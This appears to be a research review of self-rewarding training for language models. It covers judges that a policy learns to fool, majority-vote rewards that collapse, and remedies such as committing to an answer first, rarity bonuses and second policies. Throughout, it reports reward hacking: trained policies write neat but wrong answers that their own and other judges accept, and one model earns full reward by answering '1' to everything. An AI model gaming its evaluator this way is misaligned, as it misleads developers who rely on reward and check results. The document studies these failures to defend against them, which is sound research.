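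A model can also raise its reward without writing the grade itself, by finding answers that its own evaluator tends to approve. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when the evaluator answered "yes" to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. When the researchers continued training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make its evaluator answer "yes" to wrong solutions. The collapse did not happen when the researchers gave the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts.

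## When convincing errors and the model's own consensus are rewarded

Even when the judge is frozen, the policy can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Training can fail in a similar way when a vote among the model's own answers replaces the judge, because those answers can converge on one that has nothing to do with the question.

### Errors that convince the judge

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K word problems with a loop much like the original one. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted, and DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.

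Zhou also compared every final answer with the correct one. This comparison, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, never appeared in a prompt or affected training. If the judge accepts more answers but the number of correct answers doesn't rise, the judge is over-reporting.

On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. To find out whether the answers had changed or only the judge, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers from before and after training on a smaller set of questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly set out but had incorrect arithmetic. They were also shorter on average than those accepted before, so a bias towards long answers can't explain the result.

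A control experiment used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO itself. However, when Zhou repeated the loop with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and didn't rise in the other two.

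### Why the gap depends on accuracy

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is $p = at + (1-a)f$, so the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$p - a = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The inequality holds because $f$ is at most 1 and $a(1-t)$ can't be negative. If the policy is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, the pass rate is 0.91 and the gap is 0.71. The largest possible gap at that accuracy is 0.80.

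Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but in this form it can't fail, since it only restates that a pass rate can't exceed 1. With the starting accuracy in place of the current one, it could fail if training made the model less accurate. The more informative question is how close the gap comes to the limit:

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
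|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, written reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 | – |

The largest gaps appeared when Zhou kept accuracy artificially low by turning off the model's thinking mode and asking for only a short structured answer. With written reasoning, the gap was about 0.09, in a single run on a related set of problems. This artificial setup is the main limit on the result, because current models usually reason before they answer and would get nearly all of these questions right.

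Even with written reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small mostly because there were few wrong answers. Accuracy can also be low when a model reasons freely but the task is hard. Zhou let Qwen3-1.7B reason at length on recent programming problems, and it solved about 30% of them. With one program per problem, the gap was 0.20. When the model chose among 16 programs by its own judgement, the gap grew to 0.59, although the chosen programs passed the tests hardly more often (29% against 27%). This test involved no training, so selection by the model's own judgement is enough to widen the gap.

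### Asking other judges

Zhou gave the policy's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in training. The table shows how many they accepted in one of the three runs:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

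The policy was trained only against its own verdicts, but its errors became more convincing to every judge. The panel's 55% comes from the mildest of the three runs, and the average across all three was 65%. The panel had accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training, so self-judged training weakened a check that was already poor.

If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the later wrong answers. The actual share was higher because the judges tended to accept the same errors, which Zhou attributes to each judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. But independence alone would not have made this panel reliable, since each judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers by itself.

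Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge can solve the problem itself and accept only an answer that matches its own. It then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed the share of those problems that it gets wrong:

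$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when Zhou had it work without seeing the proposed answer, so a judge that solves the problems independently should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Zhou had first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been working independently of the answer it was shown.

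Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it now accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished gave about the same rate, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. When used as a training reward, this second method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the model's accuracy stayed flat.

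Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge think for longer. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem before judging had reasoning turned on and could write 2,048. Comparing the two with the same reasoning setting and token limit would show how much the commitment itself contributes.

The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's policy and judge were both Qwen3-4B, but the policy was right 21% of the time and the judge 93%, because the policy had to answer without reasoning. In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, both would have the same ability. If that ability were 20%, the limit would allow the judge to accept up to 80% of wrong answers. Ability also mattered in the programming test, where committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for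 the 1.7B one. Open-ended tasks such as essays have no final answer to match, so Zhou leaves them to future work.

### Majority vote as the reward

A majority vote among the model's own solutions can also replace its judgments, as in ScPO, which uses such votes to build preference pairs. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) based the reward on these votes at every step of a long reinforcement learning run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise.

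At first this worked almost as well as training on correct answers. At its peak, the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems was about double what it had been before training. When the model trained on MATH or old AIME competition problems, its peak accuracy was about as high as that of a model trained with the correct answers. When it trained on DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the correct answers kept improving.

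After 1,200 training steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with 1, preceded by incoherent text. This earned full reward because all 32 solutions ended in 1 and so agreed. The reward had jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

The reasoning before a rewarded wrong answer can be correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority vote as the reward. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a turning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward. The model could evidently still solve the problems, but training had taught it to discard the result.

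Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse:

- Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to decide when to stop.
- Votes that the starting model had cast before training kept the run stable, with accuracy comparable to that from fresh votes. The labels could not drift, but they also could not improve.
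- Training on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how strongly the votes agreed, prevented collapse for three passes through the data. The average reward quickly reached about 0.9, which leaves little to learn from but also little to gain by cheating.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

The vote can reward ordinary mistakes long before a model answers everything with 1. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem whose answer is 15. Seven end in 12, five end in 15, and the other four each end in a different number. The seven that end in 12 earn a reward of 1, and the rest, including the five correct solutions, earn 0.

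A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average here is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Each solution ending in 12 gets +1.13, which makes it more likely, and each of the five correct solutions gets −0.88, the same as the four stray ones.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measures the error in such a reward as its average distance from the true reward. In this example, 12 of the 16 rewards are wrong, so the error is 0.75. If 12 solutions had ended in the wrong answer and three in the right one, the error would have been 0.94. When the majority is right, the error is zero. The training signal therefore gets worse as the model becomes more confident in a mistake.

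One could instead reward each solution with its answer's share of the votes. Solutions with the majority's wrong answer would then receive 0.44, correct solutions 0.31 and the other wrong solutions 0.06 each. The error in the reward would fall to 0.42, but the majority's wrong answer would still receive the highest reward. Tan and colleagues found that training on vote shares did worse than training on the majority answer, even though vote shares give a smaller error when the majority is wrong.

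They also ran controlled experiments in which they deliberately corrupted the true reward. With the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward correct ones. Majority voting drifts toward rewarding wrong answers as training goes on.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated voting leads. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective raises it to

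$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

All other answers shrink by a common factor. With $\beta = 1$, the example develops like this:

| Answer | Start | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 15 (right) | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A real training step covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer still approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every step makes it more likely. This is sharpening with votes in place of log-probability, so it also depends on the starting model's most confident answers being correct.

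### How far the model's own signals can go

He et al. tested five rewards that don't require known correct answers, including majority vote and measures of the model's certainty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied settings such as the number of solutions per problem and the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly all the runs improved and then declined. Tuning mostly changed when the collapse happened, and even the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

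They also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward for certainty. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it had preferred at the start, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong.

Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour, whereas thousands of problems push it towards a shortcut that works on all of them. Voting is therefore safer for adapting a model to a small set of problems than for large-scale training.

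The gains from self-rewarding training may not depend entirely on the starting model being right. In one experiment, training on 32 problems where almost all the majority answers were wrong still improved scores on AIME 2024. The improvement can't have come from learning those answers, so the model may have learned something general, such as committing to one line of reasoning.

He and colleagues propose using the collapse to test the starting model. They train it on majority votes and record the step at which the reward's accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models this took from 34 to 383 steps, and the models that took longer to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. This accuracy is the agreement between the vote's reward and the true reward, so calculating it requires the correct answers, although He and colleagues write that the test needs none.

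Self-judgement can remain useful for longer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard, but checking the expression takes only simple arithmetic. He et al. trained two small models on their own verdicts in this task. The smaller model's verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the policy found ways to exploit them, and then recovered to above 50% accuracy, while its true success rate kept rising.

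### What exploration can prevent

If training narrows a model to one answer, rewarding variety might counteract it. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong that reward must be. In a simplified model of a single problem, they reward agreement with other samples and add a pull towards giving all answers equal probability. With ten possible answers, a pull below 0.10 always ends with one answer dominant, and a pull above 0.28 always ends with all ten equally likely. Between those values, the result depends on the starting point. The more one answer already leads, the stronger the pull must be to keep it from dominating.

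A more practical method gives each solution a bonus for having a rare answer. If $N$ of $G$ solutions share an answer, each gets a bonus of $c\log(G/N)$. Suppose seven of eight solutions agree. Each of the seven earns $1 + c\log(8/7)$, and the eighth earns $c\log 8$. The eighth earns more if $c\log 7 > 1$, so when $c$ is above about 0.51, the bonus stops the model from moving from near-agreement to unanimity.

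This assumes the bonus is added before GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. With seven rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the majority's advantage. A bonus added afterwards isn't tripled, so $c$ has to be above 1.55.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 MATH problems, choosing them so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps and measured how often it collapsed to one answer on problems where it had not been nearly unanimous at the start. Without a bonus, it collapsed on 66% to 79% of these problems. Applying a bonus of $c = 0.6$ before the division reduced this to at most 2%, but applying the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

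Keeping more answers alive had a price:

| Measure | No bonus | Bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution is correct | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 solutions is correct | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| An outside reward model picks a correct one from 32 | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus helps only if something else can pick the correct answer from the samples. Even when the outside reward model did the picking, the untrained model scored 60.3%, higher than either version.

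Hwang and Hwang also prove, for their simplified model, that a bonus which treats all answers alike can't change their ranking. If the answer 12 starts ahead of 15, it stays ahead. Exploration can keep the right answer available, but correcting a wrong majority requires information that distinguishes the answers by something other than popularity.

### Adding a second source of votes

Tan and colleagues take that information from a second model. Their method, RLER, trains two policies side by side and pools their solutions. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. One policy writes eight solutions, of which five reach 12, two reach 15 and one reaches something else. The other policy also writes eight, of which one reaches 12, six reach 15 and one reaches something else. The pooled vote is eight to six for 15, so the first policy's mistake is outvoted. If both policies had split their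 votes as the first one did, 12 would have won as easily as with a single model. RLER therefore trains the policies on different problems, which helps keep their mistakes from converging.

RLER also mixes the majority reward with the vote share, relying more on the majority when the pooled vote is confident. It leaves some solutions out of training, especially those with the majority answer when confidence is low. The filter is weak, keeping an average of 12.0 of 16 solutions when the majority was right and 11.3 when it was wrong. The filter lowered the reward error when the majority was wrong from 65.5% to 50.5%. After training, RLER merges the two policies into one.

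*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check a model's answers without an outside model. The first rewords each problem and uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other. The second takes the votes from a "teacher", a slow-moving average of the policy's past weights, so a sudden change in the policy can't immediately change its own labels. The third combines the two.

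When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on MATH, its average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 58.6% with majority vote, 60.3% with rewording, the slow teacher or training on correct answers, and 59.9% with rewording and the slow teacher together. Combining the two methods therefore brought no further gain on these tests. The average before training was 31.2%, but the increase from that figure overstates how much mathematics the model learned. Before training, the model scored 72.4% on a set of MATH problems but only 27.8% on the easier GSM8K, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

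Neither version of Co-rewarding rules out the worst outcome, a model that answers 1 to every question. Such a model also answers 1 to every rewording, and the slowly updated teacher eventually gives the same answer. Zhang and colleagues say only that their method makes this outcome harder to reach. Like Qu and colleagues' back-translation, rewording also misses mistakes that the model makes under both wordings.

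Tan and colleagues compared the main methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on DAPO. These are averages over six sets of competition-style problems:

| Source of the reward | A single solution is correct | At least one of eight is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Vote share | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
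| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER came within 1.4 points of training on correct answers. Most of its lead over Co-rewarding comes from two sets of AMC problems, one of which has only 40 problems, so it is less certain that RLER beats Co-rewarding than that both beat training on the model's own verdicts. Every method that trained without correct answers left the model less likely than before to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts (right-hand column).

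### A frozen judge that adjusts the vote

Voting and judging can also work together. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on geometry problems without their answers. The model writes eight solutions, and a frozen copy of the starting model gives each a score $s$ from 0 to 1 for its answer, its reasoning and its use of the image. The reward is the answer's share of the votes multiplied by

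$$g(s) = 1 + 0.2\,\sigma(s - 0.95) - 0.2\,\sigma(0.40 - s)$$

minus a penalty for breaking the required format. The multiplier keeps the judge from dominating the reward.

On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, the starting model scored 25.0%. Several training signals gave these results:

| Training signal | MathVision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote share alone | 25.2% |
| Judge's score alone | 27.3% |
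| Majority vote | 27.5% |
| Correct answers | 29.1% |
| Vote share adjusted by the judge | 30.1% |
| The same, with a different way of comparing rewards within a group | 30.9% |

The full method also preserved more variety than majority vote. The chance that at least one of ten answers was correct was 66% before training, 64% after the full method and 58% after majority vote. Training took 1.4 times as long as with majority vote because the judge had to read every solution.

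The judge's score has little effect on the reward in this formula, although Wu and colleagues present the method as a way to keep a wrong majority from reinforcing itself. With their settings, the multiplier ranges only from 0.94 for the lowest score to 1.03 for the highest. Suppose four of the eight solutions share a wrong answer and three give the right one. Even if the judge scores the wrong solutions 0 and the right ones 1, each wrong solution receives a reward of 0.47 and each right one 0.39. With eight solutions, the judge's scores can determine which of two answers is rewarded more only if the answers have equal votes. The gains are more likely to come from ranking solutions that reach the same answer, since these have the same vote share and differ only in the judge's score.

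The narrow range also limits how much a policy can gain by deceiving the judge. This protection is useful because the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and Zhou's policies learned to write errors that such a copy accepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed judge will eventually limit how much the policy can improve, as Chu and colleagues also argued.
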